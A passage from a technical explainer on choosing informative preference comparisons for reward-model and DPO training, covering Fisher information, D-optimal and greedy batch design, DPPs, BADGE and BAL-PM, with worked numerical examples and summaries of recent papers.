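Its slope with respect to w is (y − p)ψ, and the Fisher information is the average of that slope times itself. The average square of y − p is p(1 − p), so one query contributes p(1 − p)ψψᵀ, where ψψᵀ is a square table holding the product of every pair of entries in ψ. Answers are independent given w, so the contributions of a batch add up:

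M = Σ p(1 − p) ψψᵀ

For the cautious passenger and the query ψ = (1, −2), p is 0.27 and p(1 − p) is 0.197. The query contributes 0.197 to the entry for speed, 0.786 to the entry for distance and −0.393 to the two entries that link them. The determinant of this table is 0, because one comparison can't determine both weights. Adding any multiple of (2, 1) to w leaves w·ψ unchanged, so the answer gives no information about w in that direction. Getting that information requires a query whose ψ is not a multiple of (1, −2).

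Each term has two parts. The first, p(1 − p), is the variance of the answer, which is largest at p = ½ and close to 0 when the answer is nearly certain. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such a question to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. The second part, ψψᵀ, gives the direction of the feature difference and grows with the square of its length.

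These parts pull against each other. Exaggerating a trade-off makes ψ longer but also makes the answer easier to predict. Here is the passenger's query stretched by different amounts:

| Feature difference ψ | Chance of choosing A | p(1 − p) | Information, relative to squared length of (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 0.27 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| (2, −4) | 0.12 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| (2.4, −4.8) | 0.08 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
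| (4, −8) | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| (6, −12) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The best version is one the passenger turns down about 92% of the time. A rule that selected only for uncertain answers would shrink the trade-off until the two routes were identical, which is the flaw in volume removal.

### The determinant and the greedy rule

With plenty of answers, the inverse of M approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. The plausible values of w then fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det(M). D-optimal design chooses the queries that maximise the determinant, which minimises this volume. The determinant is the product of the information along the ellipsoid's axes, so it is zero if no question covers some direction. Changing a feature's units, say from miles per hour to kilometres per hour, multiplies every batch's determinant by the same amount and doesn't affect the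 choice. It can change the batch that clustering or a DPP selects, because rescaling a feature changes the distances between queries.

If a batch has fewer queries than there are features, det(M) is 0 however good the questions are. The system therefore starts from a matrix A, which represents earlier answers or a prior belief about w, and values a batch by

log det(A + M) − log det(A)

If the belief about w is Gaussian and its covariance shrinks as this formula predicts, the joint information gain is half the increase, in nats rather than bits. D-optimal design is therefore another stand-in for joint gain, but it uses the model's predicted answers.

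It is convenient to fold the answer variance into the query by writing v = √(p(1 − p)) ψ. Adding one query multiplies the determinant by a simple factor:

det(A + vvᵀ) = det(A) · (1 + vᵀA⁻¹v)

Greedy selection therefore adds the query with the largest vᵀA⁻¹v. If p(1 − p) is the same for every query, that is the one with the largest ψᵀA⁻¹ψ. The system then updates the inverse without recalculating it from scratch:

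new A⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹v)(A⁻¹v)ᵀ / (1 + vᵀA⁻¹v)

Neither step needs the person's answer. Once the system has an estimate of p, it can update A as though the first question had been answered, pick the second, and continue until the batch is full. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this to train agents. Their method collects a batch of trajectory pairs, uses optimal design to select the informative ones, and lets annotators label them in parallel. The resulting agents were competitive with agents trained on the reward itself, and needed few comparisons.

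Suppose A is the identity matrix and the pool contains three queries, with p(1 − p) already folded in:

| Query v | Score at the start | Score after picking (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 9 | – |
| (2.9, 0) | 8.41 | 0.84 |
| (0, 1.5) | 2.25 | 2.25 |

For a batch of two, top-k selection takes the first two queries, which gives a determinant of 18.41 and a log-determinant of 2.91. Greedy selection also starts with (3, 0), but this choice lowers the near-copy's score by 90%, so greedy selection takes (0, 1.5) next. Its batch has a determinant of 32.5 and a log-determinant of 3.48.

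If all three vectors were a tenth as long, the greedy rule would choose the near-copy second. The near-copy's score would fall only from 0.084 to 0.077 after the first pick, while (0, 1.5) would become (0, 0.15) and score 0.023. Short vectors represent questions whose answers depend only weakly on w, so this result agrees with the earlier finding that repeats lose little of their value when answers are noisy.

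The first version also shows that the Gaussian approximation can overestimate information gain. It gives 1.66 bits for (3, 0), although a single comparison can't provide more than 1. The formula is more reliable when each answer changes the belief only slightly.

### How it differs from the DPP's determinant

If A is the identity, a standard identity turns the determinant over features into one over queries:

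det(I + M) = det(I + L)

Here L is the kernel with entries vᵢ·vⱼ. A DPP with this kernel would score the same batch by det(L), so the two criteria differ only by the added identity matrix.

That addition matters most for repeated questions. In the example, the queries (3, 0) and (2.9, 0) point in the same direction, so det(L) is 0 and the DPP would never choose them together. D-optimal design scores the pair at 18.41, which is less than the alternative but more than the 10 that (3, 0) achieves alone. D-optimal design will therefore repeat a question if nothing better is available. Asking (3, 0) twice gives a determinant of 19, which beats pairing it with any query (0, b) where b is below about 0.95.

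Because of the identity matrix, adding a query can never lower det(I + L), so greedy selection again achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible increase in the log-determinant, given the current estimates of p, a guarantee it lacks with the DPP. D-optimal design also avoids the DPP's problem with swapped options, because ψψᵀ is the same whichever option is called A.

### Searching a hundred million pairs

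Greedy design takes little computation for a shortlist of 200 queries, but a collection of 15,000 items contains 112.5 million possible pairs. With 400 features, calculating vᵀA⁻¹v separately for each pair takes about 18 trillion multiplications per pick. *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (Guo, Dy and colleagues, 2019) reduces the computation by using the fact that each item appears in many pairs.

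Their method factorises A⁻¹ into UᵀU and multiplies each item's feature vector x by U. The score of a pair is then the squared distance between its two transformed items:

(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀA⁻¹(xᵢ − xⱼ) = ‖Uxᵢ − Uxⱼ‖²

The slow multiplication now happens once per item instead of once per pair. A further version calculates one number per item after each pick and lowers each pair's score by the squared difference between its two items' numbers.

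The other speed-up, lazy greedy selection, relies on submodularity. A query's score never rises as the batch grows, so an old score is an upper limit on the new one. The system recalculates the leading query's score and, if it is still higher than every other query's old score, selects that query without recalculating the rest. On synthetic data with 15,000 items, factorisation and lazy selection together took less than an hour, while the plain greedy algorithm took more than 10 days. Both methods choose the same queries. Lazy selection saves less time when there are few features, because each pick then changes many of the other scores.

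Guo and colleagues also tested how well models learned from the chosen comparisons. On retinal images from premature babies, D-optimal batches of every size beat random ones. On a film-recommendation dataset with only 10 features, they beat random batches only at sizes below 100, probably because a larger random batch covers all 10 directions anyway. Selection by mutual information sometimes produced a more accurate model, but it took 100 to 1,000 times as long as even the plain greedy algorithm.

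### Applying the design to a neural reward model

A neural reward model isn't linear in w, so M has no exact counterpart. Shen and colleagues treat the output of the second-to-last layer as the features φ and apply the linear formula to the last layer alone. They retrain the whole network after each batch, so the features change as well.

They tested two versions. D-opt maximises the determinant of the information from the new batch alone, while the past-aware version adds the information from all previous answers, which corresponds to including A. In a two-dimensional illustration, D-opt often compared many different points with the same anchor point, which spread out the questions while keeping many of them hard to predict.

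The main experiments compared eight selection methods on replies from three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B) and on two datasets covering helpfulness and harmlessness. The alternatives included choosing pairs with the least predictable answers, choosing pairs with the largest predicted reward gaps, and BatchBALD. In each round, Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts with 10 replies each and sampled 20,000 candidate pairs. An existing reward model supplied the preferences. They measured how well the trained model ranked 500 replies to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was.

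Both D-optimal versions needed fewer labels than the alternatives to reach the same performance, and their results varied less across the five runs. The other methods were often unstable during training. The advantage held for batches of 125 to 1,000 comparisons. However, the annotator was a single model with one fixed scoring function, so the tests don't include people who disagree or have no settled preference.

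A second experiment allowed comparisons between replies to different prompts. This usually made every method more efficient, and it helped the method based on unpredictable answers most. Fisher information suggests this is because replies to different prompts can have equal rewards but very different features, which makes the answer uncertain and ψ long. Two replies to the same prompt with similar rewards may also have similar features, which makes ψ short.

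It is less clear that people could answer such questions. A reward model can score a recipe and a legal summary on one scale, but a person may have no idea which is the better reply. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes a single scale across prompts. They also warn that the reward may change so sharply from one prompt to the next that what is learned from one doesn't apply to the other.

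### A shortcut that lets near-copies back in

Finding the best batch among 20,000 pairs is hard, so Shen and colleagues use an approximation. They imagine putting the entire pool into the batch, calculate how much the determinant would fall if each query's weight were reduced slightly, and keep the queries with the largest effects. A query's effect is proportional to vᵀT⁻¹v, where T is the total information from the pool and A.

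This gives every query a separate score, so the final step is to select the k queries with the highest scores. Overlap affects the scores only through the pool. When the pool has many queries in one direction, T becomes large and all of those queries score lower, but the scores don't change as the batch fills up.

The shortcut can work well. In the three-query example with A = I, it ranks (0, 1.5) first and (3, 0) second, which is the best batch. But adding a second copy of (0, 1.5) to the pool changes the result:

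| Query v | Shortcut score, three queries | Shortcut score, with a second copy |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.489 | 0.489 |
| (2.9, 0) | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| (0, 1.5) | 0.692 | 0.409 |
| (0, 1.5), second copy | – | 0.409 |

Each copy gets only part of the credit for their shared direction, so both rank below the near-duplicates. The shortcut then picks (3, 0) and (2.9, 0), which have a log-determinant of 2.91, although the batch with a log-determinant of 3.48 is still available. The plain version, which leaves out A, makes the same error only when there is a third copy.

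It can also fill a batch with copies from an unusual part of the pool. The last layer in the main experiments has 64 units, so the scores of all 20,000 pairs add up to at most 64, or about 0.003 per pair on average. Ten copies of a question in a direction that no other question covers would each score about 0.1 in the plain version, roughly 30 times the average, so all ten would probably enter a batch of 500.

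Shen and colleagues mention drawing queries at random in proportion to these scores as an alternative, much as PowerBALD does with information gain. True greedy selection would also be practical at this size. With the update described above, computing the scores needed to choose 500 queries from 20,000 takes roughly 640 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The strong results therefore support scoring queries by Fisher information, but they don't measure how well a D-optimal batch would perform.

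### Designs that ignore predicted answers

The factor p(1 − p) depends on w, which the system is trying to learn. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) therefore leaves this factor out and maximises the determinant of Σ ψψᵀ. When features and weights are bounded, p(1 − p) can't fall below some positive value, so maximising the simpler determinant still raises a lower bound on the true information. However, the error bounds have a worse constant as a result.

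Because this design doesn't depend on any answers, the system can work it out before labelling starts. The method, called Dope, finds the best distribution over questions and draws the whole labelling budget from it in one batch. The distribution never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different questions for d features, however large the pool is. A classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that the same distribution also minimises the largest prediction variance over the pool. Mukherjee and colleagues extend the theorem to questions that ask people to rank several answers.

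Random sampling does not offer this protection. If only one question in 2,000 involves a certain feature, random sampling picks that question once every 2,000 draws on average, while an optimal design gives it a substantial share of the budget.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope on 2,000 questions from each of two datasets, using simulated answers from a model they had fitted to real preferences. On Nectar, where each query asked for a ranking of five replies, Dope needed 150 queries to match what its closest competitor achieved with 500. On pairs from an Anthropic dataset, it needed 300 to match what the other methods achieved with 1,000. Dope also beat a clustering method based on k-medoids, but this wasn't a fair test of clustering because that method described each question by the average of its replies' features, which gives little information about what could be learned from comparing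 the replies.

For longer rankings, the number of possible sets of K items quickly becomes too large to search in full. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) computes the design step by step and examines only a random selection of the sets at each step.

Whether ignoring p matters depends on the pool of questions. Between p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, the factor p(1 − p) varies only from 0.21 to 0.25, so omitting it barely changes the ranking. At p = 0.95 the factor is 0.048, and omitting it overstates the question's value about fivefold. This error is especially likely because a design that ignores p favours questions with long feature differences, and their answers tend to be predictable.

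The evidence is similarly divided. Mukherjee and colleagues found no benefit from a more adaptive design for pairs, while Shen and colleagues found that including p(1 − p) improved results. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the simplified design isn't guaranteed to be optimal. In their simulation with five features and 1,000 labels, when questions were chosen one at a time, the simplified design had an average error in the weights of 1.84, compared with 1.48 for a design that used the current estimate of p. However, the simplified design did better in their test on real preferences.

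### Choosing the annotator as well as the question

That test was part of a study of a wider problem, in which annotators differ in how reliably they choose the better reply. In the study's model, each annotator has a consistency β for each topic, and βw·ψ replaces w·ψ. An answer then contributes β²p(1 − p)ψψᵀ, and the system picks the question and annotator that together most increase the determinant.

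A less consistent annotator can sometimes provide more information than a more consistent one. Suppose one annotator has β = 2 and another has β = 0.5. On a close question with w·ψ = 0.5, the more consistent annotator provides about 13 times as much information. On a lopsided question with w·ψ = 4, the less consistent annotator provides about 20 times as much, because the more consistent one almost always gives the same answer, while the other's occasional mistakes help to show how large the gap is. This holds only if β is known accurately and mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model. Mistakes caused by a fixed bias would not help to measure the gap.

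In the simulation, choosing both question and annotator gave an average error of 1.25, compared with 3.30 for choosing both at random. Random selection also made the determinant of the estimate's covariance about 34,000 times larger. Because the determinant is the product of the variances in five directions, this means the typical error in each direction was only about three times larger.

Liu and colleagues then used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, with annotators in 14 groups and questions in 22 topics. Each method collected 5,000 labels and trained a reward model, which chose the best of two to four replies. The table gives the average human rating of the replies it chose:

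| How questions were chosen | How annotators were chosen | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | D-optimal | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Random | D-optimal | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| D-optimal, ignoring p | Random | 68.76 | 68.73 |
| Random | Random | 68.71 | 69.27 |
| D-optimal | Random | 68.45 | 68.43 |

Choosing both gave the best result at each batch size, although it beat random selection by only 1.0 and 0.5 points. Choosing questions alone did worse than random selection. The estimates of β came from preference data, so a new project would have to collect some labels before using the method.

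The way the batches were built may explain the weak results for questions. Liu and colleagues score every combination and take the top K, without updating the matrix inside the batch. This did little harm in the simulation, where the error rose only from 1.25 to 1.35 as the batch size went from 1 to 100. But 1,000 labels in batches of 100 allow ten updates for five features, so even if each batch concentrates on one direction, later batches can cover the others. The PRISM experiment had 3,072 features and only 50 to 100 updates. Updating the matrix after every pick would avoid this problem without extra answers.

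### Designs for direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It scores a reply by how much training has raised the chatbot's probability of producing it, relative to a reference model, which is usually the chatbot before this stage of training.

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the same design carries over to DPO if only the last layer changes. The information is again a sum of p(1 − p)ψψᵀ, up to a constant factor, but p now also depends on the reference model. A pair in which the reference model strongly favors one response can therefore be more or less informative than it would be for an ordinary reward model with the same features.

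Their online algorithm, ADPO, chooses unlabelled pairs. A second version, ADPO+, starts with pairs that are already labelled. It uses all the labels to estimate p in advance, then selects a subset of the pairs to save training time. Both versions select greedily, considering 256 random candidates for each pick to save computation. ADPO refits the model only when the number of labels reaches a power of two, so collecting 1,024 labels takes about ten refits. The matrix still changes after every pick, but in practice ADPO works like a batch method whose batches keep doubling.

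Kveton and colleagues prove that the largest error in the predicted log-odds shrinks roughly in proportion to d/√n for d features and n labels. Quadrupling the labels therefore halves the bound. The proof assumes that the last-layer model is correct and that the pool contains sufficiently varied prompts and replies. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin et al. (2026) drop the assumption of a linear reward and choose the data using the language model that is being trained. They report better results than earlier methods on several models and real preference datasets.

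### When only the winner matters

D-optimal design aims to estimate every reward difference precisely, but in many applications we only need to know which reply is better. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 2 ± 1 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but the better reply in that pair is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that the next label should go to the second pair.

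Their objective divides each pair's uncertainty by its true reward difference and minimises the largest result over the pool:

minimise the maximum of ψᵀM⁻¹ψ / (w·ψ)²

The benefit can be large when a few comparisons are much closer than the rest. Suppose there are ten unrelated trade-offs, nine with a reward difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. A design that treats all directions alike spreads its questions almost evenly and needs a number of labels proportional to 10/0.1², or 1,000. A design that stops asking about pairs once their order is clear needs a number proportional to 10 + 1/0.1², or 110.

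Since the true differences are unknown, the algorithm estimates them in rounds and drops pairs as their winners become clear. Zhao and Jun prove that the main term in the number of labels it needs is close to the minimum for any method that reliably finds every winner. The gap consists of logarithmic factors and a constant that grows with how lopsided the most lopsided comparison in the pool is. The proof also requires a preliminary round of labelling, which by its formula would take more than three million labels for a pool of 100 queries with 15 features. When they tested a pool of that size, they used a practical version that starts with 75 labels.

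In that test, 40 of the 100 queries had small reward differences and shared a direction. The practical algorithm established more winners than five other methods at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it kept selecting the 40 hard queries and collected little information about the other directions.

For larger pools, Zhao and Jun propose a greedy rule that picks the pair with the largest value of uncertainty minus estimated reward difference. The proof doesn't cover this rule. They tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data in batches of 50, using features from a frozen language model, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Models trained on the pairs it picked predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained using any of the five alternatives. When the trained models chose the best of eight new replies,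 two separate judge models also favoured the greedy rule, but its lead over D-optimal design was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

In the accuracy test, D-optimal design started strongly and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. By Zhao and Jun's own argument, covering every direction is useful early on, when all of them are uncertain. Later, many winners are clear, but D-optimal design still uses labels to measure how much they win by. This explains the stall better than the reason Zhao and Jun give, which is that D-optimal design ignores the labels it collects. Their formula for it includes p(1 − p) at the current estimate, so the labels do influence its choices.

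If the objective is to find the winner of every pair, most of the labeling budget can go to close calls, where the choice matters least. A pair with a reward difference of 0.01 can need about 10,000 times as many labels as a pair with a difference of 1, yet a chatbot that picks the wrong reply from the closer pair lowers the reward by only 0.01.

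## What makes two comparisons similar, and spreading a batch over prompts

Clustering, successive elimination and DPPs all need a measure of how alike two questions are. A poor measure can make them keep duplicates and throw out new questions. Ash, Zhang and colleagues saw this happen with classifiers in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019). They tested a rule that picks examples whose internal features in the network are far apart. On complex data, it often did worse than random selection unless the network was convolutional, a design suited to images. They attribute this to the other networks' features not being meaningful, so that a random draw represented the data better than a batch spread out over those features.

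Comparison queries add two difficulties of their own. The order of the options is arbitrary, and the length of ψ affects how people answer.

### Swapping the two options

"A or B?" and "B or A?" are the same question, but swapping the options turns ψ into −ψ. Suppose ψ = (1, 0), so route A is one unit faster than route B and otherwise the same. The swapped query has ψ = (−1, 0), a distance of 2 from the original. With σ = 1, the Gaussian kernel used in the DPP gives the two queries a similarity of e^(−2), or 0.135.

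A question about a different feature, ψ = (0, 1), has a similarity of 0.368 to the first one, so under this kernel the reversed copy is less similar to the original than a question about a different feature is. If all three queries have the same score, the determinant is proportional to 0.98 for the question and its reversed copy, and to 0.86 for the question and the new one. The most probable batch of two is therefore the question and its reversed copy, even though they ask the same thing.

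If a system randomly orders the two trajectories in each comparison, about half of all near-copies will be reversed. Distance can still be used to filter out copies in the same order, so a cluster of ten near-copies shrinks to about two, one in each order. In the worst case, the remaining reversed copies waste half the batch.

One remedy is a fixed sign convention, such as always calling the faster route A, which makes the reversed copies above identical. However, the convention can place similar comparisons far apart when two routes are almost equally fast. Feature differences of (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1) represent nearly the same comparison, but the convention reverses the second to (0.01, −1), which puts it 2 units from the first instead of 0.02. With two or more features, every such convention has this problem somewhere. Turning ψ gradually through 180 degrees produces −ψ, so the convention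 must swap the options at some point along the way.

Another remedy is to measure the distance twice, the second time with one comparison's options swapped, and keep the smaller value. This suits k-medoids and successive elimination, which need only pairwise distances. It can fail for a DPP, because the resulting similarity matrix isn't always a valid kernel. For example, four feature differences of length 1, spaced 45 degrees apart, give a determinant of −0.14 when σ = 1, but a DPP needs determinants that aren't negative because it sets each batch's probability in proportion to them.

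For a DPP, averaging the Gaussian similarities for the two orders is safer, with the average rescaled so that every query has a similarity of 1 to itself. A query and its reversed copy then also have a similarity of 1. This also raises the similarity between (1, 0) and (0, 1) from 0.37 to 0.65, so σ should probably be smaller than before.

A distance-based rule can also borrow ψψᵀ, the sign-blind table from D-optimal design. It doesn't have to build the table, because the squared distance between two of them is

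‖ψ₁‖⁴ + ‖ψ₂‖⁴ − 2(ψ₁·ψ₂)²

This is 0 for a question and its reverse, and 2 for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

### Doubling the difference

Doubling ψ does change the question. It doubles w·ψ, the difference in score, so the person chooses the better option more consistently.

Someone who never makes mistakes would give the same answer to ψ and 2ψ, so asking both wastes a label. The simulated users in Biyik and colleagues' 2024 experiments made no mistakes, but the Gaussian kernel could still assign such a pair a low similarity.

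When answers are noisy, the two queries differ in value because a longer ψ can provide more or less information about the same combination of weights, as with the passenger's stretched query.

Dividing every ψ by its length would make the two queries identical. This correctly groups them by topic but removes the information about which one is worth asking, so the system needs a separate score to choose between them.

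### Four measures and their blind spots

Questions can be compared by their feature differences. The main alternatives are to compare their prompts, the effect an answer would have on the model, or the behaviour that the learned reward would produce.

| Measure | Repeats it catches | Repeats it misses | New questions it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature difference | Different items that pose the same trade-off | Reversed copies, unless the measure ignores sign | Questions about qualities the features leave out |
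| Prompt embedding | Several questions about the same or similar prompts | Different prompts whose replies pose the same choice | A new kind of choice between replies to the same prompt |
| Loss gradient | Questions whose predicted answers would change the model in the same way | Near-copies on opposite sides of a tie | Lopsided questions, which all have short gradients |
| Predicted behaviour | Questions that differ only in ways that don't matter in use | Overlap that the sampled weights don't show | Questions that matter only outside the test situations |

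A prompt embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to summarise a prompt. Two comparisons can have very different prompt embeddings but nearly the same feature difference ψ, because subtracting the features of two replies to the same prompt removes much of what they share, including the subject. For example, a choice between a long and a short recipe may have nearly the same ψ as a choice between a long and a short explanation of a tax rule.

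If the reward model is truly linear in its features, these two questions are duplicates, because ψ determines everything we can learn from the answer. But if people want long tax explanations and short recipes, and the features don't capture this, the two questions are different. One reason to spread a batch over prompts is to guard against this kind of error in the model.

### BADGE and the effect of an answer

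The method that Ash and colleagues propose, BADGE, compares examples by how their labels would change the model:

1. Treat the model's own prediction for each example as if it were the correct answer.
2. Calculate the loss gradient, which shows how strongly, and in which direction, training on that answer would change the last layer's weights.
3. Build the batch with k-means++, a method for choosing the starting points of a clustering algorithm. It draws each new example with probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch.

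This favours examples that are uncertain and varied without needing a σ or γ. Ash and colleagues also tried drawing from a k-DPP over the same gradients, which produced almost equally accurate classifiers but was much slower than k-means++. BADGE generally matched or beat the best of the other methods across image and tabular datasets, three network designs and batches of 100 to 10,000.

The k-means++ step can still pick an uninformative example. Suppose the first gradient in the batch is (2, 0). An informative example at (0, 1) has a squared distance of 5 from it, and an example with a gradient of zero has a squared distance of 4, so the second is almost as likely to be drawn. If most of the pool is uninformative, the second draw will probably be uninformative too. The other uninformative examples are then close to one already in the batch, so the method rarely picks another and wastes only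 about one label per batch.

With a linear reward model, the length of a comparison query's gradient is ‖ψ‖ times the probability of the less likely answer. Its direction depends on which item the model expects to win, so swapping A and B leaves the gradient unchanged.

But the sign problem comes back near a tie. For the cautious passenger, with w = (0.6, 0.8), consider these two near-copies:

| Feature difference ψ | Chance of choosing A | Predicted winner | Loss gradient |
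|---|---|---|---|
| (4.1, −3) | 0.515 | A | (−1.99, 1.46) |
| (3.9, −3) | 0.485 | B | (1.89, −1.46) |

The feature differences are 0.2 apart, but the gradients are 4.85 apart because the predicted winner has changed. For a given size of ψ, the gradient is also longest when the two options are almost equally likely to win, so BADGE is likely to pick both comparisons. Comparing the outer products of the gradients would fix this, just as comparing ψψᵀ does for feature differences.

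BADGE handles scale better, though not perfectly. The queries (1, −2) and (2, −4) have gradients of (0.27, −0.54) and (0.24, −0.48), only 0.07 apart, so BADGE treats them as near-repeats. But the longer query has about twice as much Fisher information. The gradients don't reflect this difference because BADGE computes them using the predicted answer, but most of the longer query's information comes from the chance of getting the less likely one.

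Scoring examples by their gradients doesn't guarantee a varied batch. The rule in *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026) scores each example by how far its gradient lies from a summary of the labelled data. It was competitive with BADGE overall, but it scores examples independently, so a batch may contain several with similar gradients. The paper suggests also checking the angle between gradients. For comparisons, that check would have to treat opposite directions as the same.

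### Gradients inside a chatbot

ActiveDPO (Lin et al.) uses gradients to choose data for direct preference optimisation. It calculates how each reply's implicit reward would respond to small changes in the chatbot's weights, then subtracts one reply's gradient from the other's. This difference replaces ψ in a greedy optimal design that updates its matrix after every pick, so a comparison with its two replies swapped counts as a repeat.

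A full gradient has as many entries as the chatbot has weights. Lin et al. therefore compute gradients only for a small set of added weights, known as LoRA, and compress each gradient to 8,192 dimensions by random projection, which approximately preserves angles and lengths. Results were worse with fewer dimensions and no better with more.

They also rescale the gradients to length 1, because gradient length varies with the length of the text and would otherwise bias the selection. They describe this bias inconsistently, saying first that the unscaled rule would favour short texts and then that it favours long ones. Rescaling improved the results on WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers. It made little difference on Reddit summaries, and Lin et al. attribute this to the summaries' more uniform lengths.

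In each round of the main experiments, the system chose 50 pairs from a pool of 3,000. Across three language models and two datasets, chatbots trained on these pairs produced replies with higher average rewards than chatbots trained on random pairs or on pairs chosen by two other active methods. The differences between methods tended to be smaller on the larger models. One reward model per dataset both labelled the pairs and scored the replies, so the tests don't show whether people would agree.

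Another experiment by Lin et al. suggests that the best questions depend on the model. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2B on different data, then trained each on the same three sets of preferences. The set that worked best for one copy worked worst for the other. A fixed embedding from an outside model would have represented those sets identically for both copies.

### Questions that matter for behaviour

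Two reward models can have different weights and still lead to the same choices. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that asking questions to distinguish between such models is wasteful.

Their method first measures agreement between two reward functions. One version measures how well each function predicts the choices implied by the other on a set of test comparisons. Another checks whether the two give similar relative rewards to a set of trajectories. A third uses EPIC, a distance that ignores certain reward changes that don't affect the best behaviour. A query's score is the expected agreement between two weight vectors drawn at random from the belief updated with the answer. The system can calculate this from samples of the current belief, without drawing new samples for each possible answer.

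Take the four passenger types from the discussion of joint selection, who are cautious or hurried and prefer motorways or city streets. Suppose the car will operate only in a town with no motorways, so two weight vectors agree if they describe the same level of caution. Before any questions, two random draws agree 50% of the time:

| Questions asked | Expected agreement about caution |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
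| Road type | 50% |
| Comfort | 82% |
| Comfort and road type | 82% |
| Comfort and its near-copy | 87% |

Joint information gain ranked the road-type query above the near-copy. The behavioural score ranks the near-copy higher, because a second noisy answer about caution is useful here and an answer about motorways isn't.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on problems where a reward learned in one setting had to work in another. In the first, the system learned a reward from questions about trajectories with 15 features, then applied it to trajectories whose features followed a different distribution. In the second, it learned where a robot arm should hold a spoon to feed a patient, then transferred the reward to a different make of arm. In the last, it learned a reward for writing quality from comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary advice, and they tested that reward on a philosophy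 forum.

The behavioural scores beat information gain in all three settings. On the Reddit task, the version based on predicted choices outperformed the version based on relative rewards even on the relative-reward measure. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because the questions are chosen one at a time without looking ahead.

The answers came from simulated people, who picked the higher-reward option about 95% of the time, and the system asked one question at a time. Extending the score to a batch is simple in principle, because a batch of k comparisons is like one question with 2ᵏ possible answers, but the computation would grow as it does for BatchBALD. The 63% guarantee also doesn't hold in general, since its proof requires the measure of agreement to have diminishing returns, and common measures may not.

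With the behavioural score, what counts as a repeat depends on the test situations. If they include no near-collisions, a question about crashing may appear to have no effect on behaviour. DUO's clustering by predicted reward has a similar weakness when the model hasn't yet learned to reward a feature, but the behavioural score can be wrong even when the belief is accurate, because of the test situations the designer chose.

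### How BAL-PM spreads questions over prompts

A pool of chatbot comparisons often contains several pairs of replies to the same prompt. If the reward model is uncertain about that prompt, every pair can score highly, and top-k selection may take them all. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) identified this as a reason for the poor results of earlier Bayesian methods, in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term for prompt variety to the usual information gain:

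score = ensemble disagreement + β × gain in prompt entropy

Disagreement is the BALD score, computed from an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. Prompt entropy measures how widely the acquired prompts spread over the language model's embedding space, and β sets its weight.

The system selects a batch as follows:

1. Compute the disagreement score of every query in the pool.
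2. For each prompt, find the distance to its kth nearest neighbour among all the prompts, labelled or not.
3. Count how many prompts within that distance the system has already acquired.
4. Give each prompt a higher entropy score if its neighbours are far away and a lower one if the system has already acquired many of them.
5. Add the query with the highest combined score to the batch, update the neighbour counts, and repeat until the batch is full.
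6. Collect the labels, retrain the ensemble and start again.

Using the whole pool in step 2 helps most at the start, when there are too few labelled prompts to reliably describe a space with thousands of dimensions. Including unlabelled prompts takes no extra work. Neither training nor labelling changes the embeddings, so the system needs to calculate the distances only once.

In nearest-neighbour estimators of this kind, the first acquired neighbour lowers a prompt's score twice as much as the second and three times as much as the third. The penalty therefore makes repeats less likely but still allows them.

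Suppose one prompt has two pairs of replies, with disagreement scores of 0.30 and 0.29, and an unrelated prompt has a pair that scores 0.20. The entropy terms start out equal, and β is set so that the first acquired neighbour lowers a pair's score by 0.15. BAL-PM first picks the pair that scores 0.30. The other pair for that prompt then falls to 0.14, so BAL-PM next picks the pair from the unrelated prompt.

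BAL-PM updates only the neighbour counts as it builds a batch. The disagreement scores stay fixed until the system has collected the labels and retrained the ensemble, so BAL-PM doesn't calculate how much one label would reveal about another. It therefore needs far less computation than joint selection, but it accounts for redundancy only among prompts.

### What the prompt term achieved

Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They also tested the resulting models on preferences between news summaries from CNN/DM. To match random selection's performance, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels for the TL;DR test and 68% fewer for the CNN/DM test.

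BALD did no better than random selection on TL;DR. About 30% of the queries in each of its batches repeated a prompt already in the batch. BAL-PM with β = 0 is top-k selection by BALD score, so this result also shows that BAL-PM's saving on TL;DR disappears without the prompt term.

BAL-PM also outperformed the randomised versions of BALD. Unlike a random draw, it can limit repeats even when one cluster fills much of the pool.

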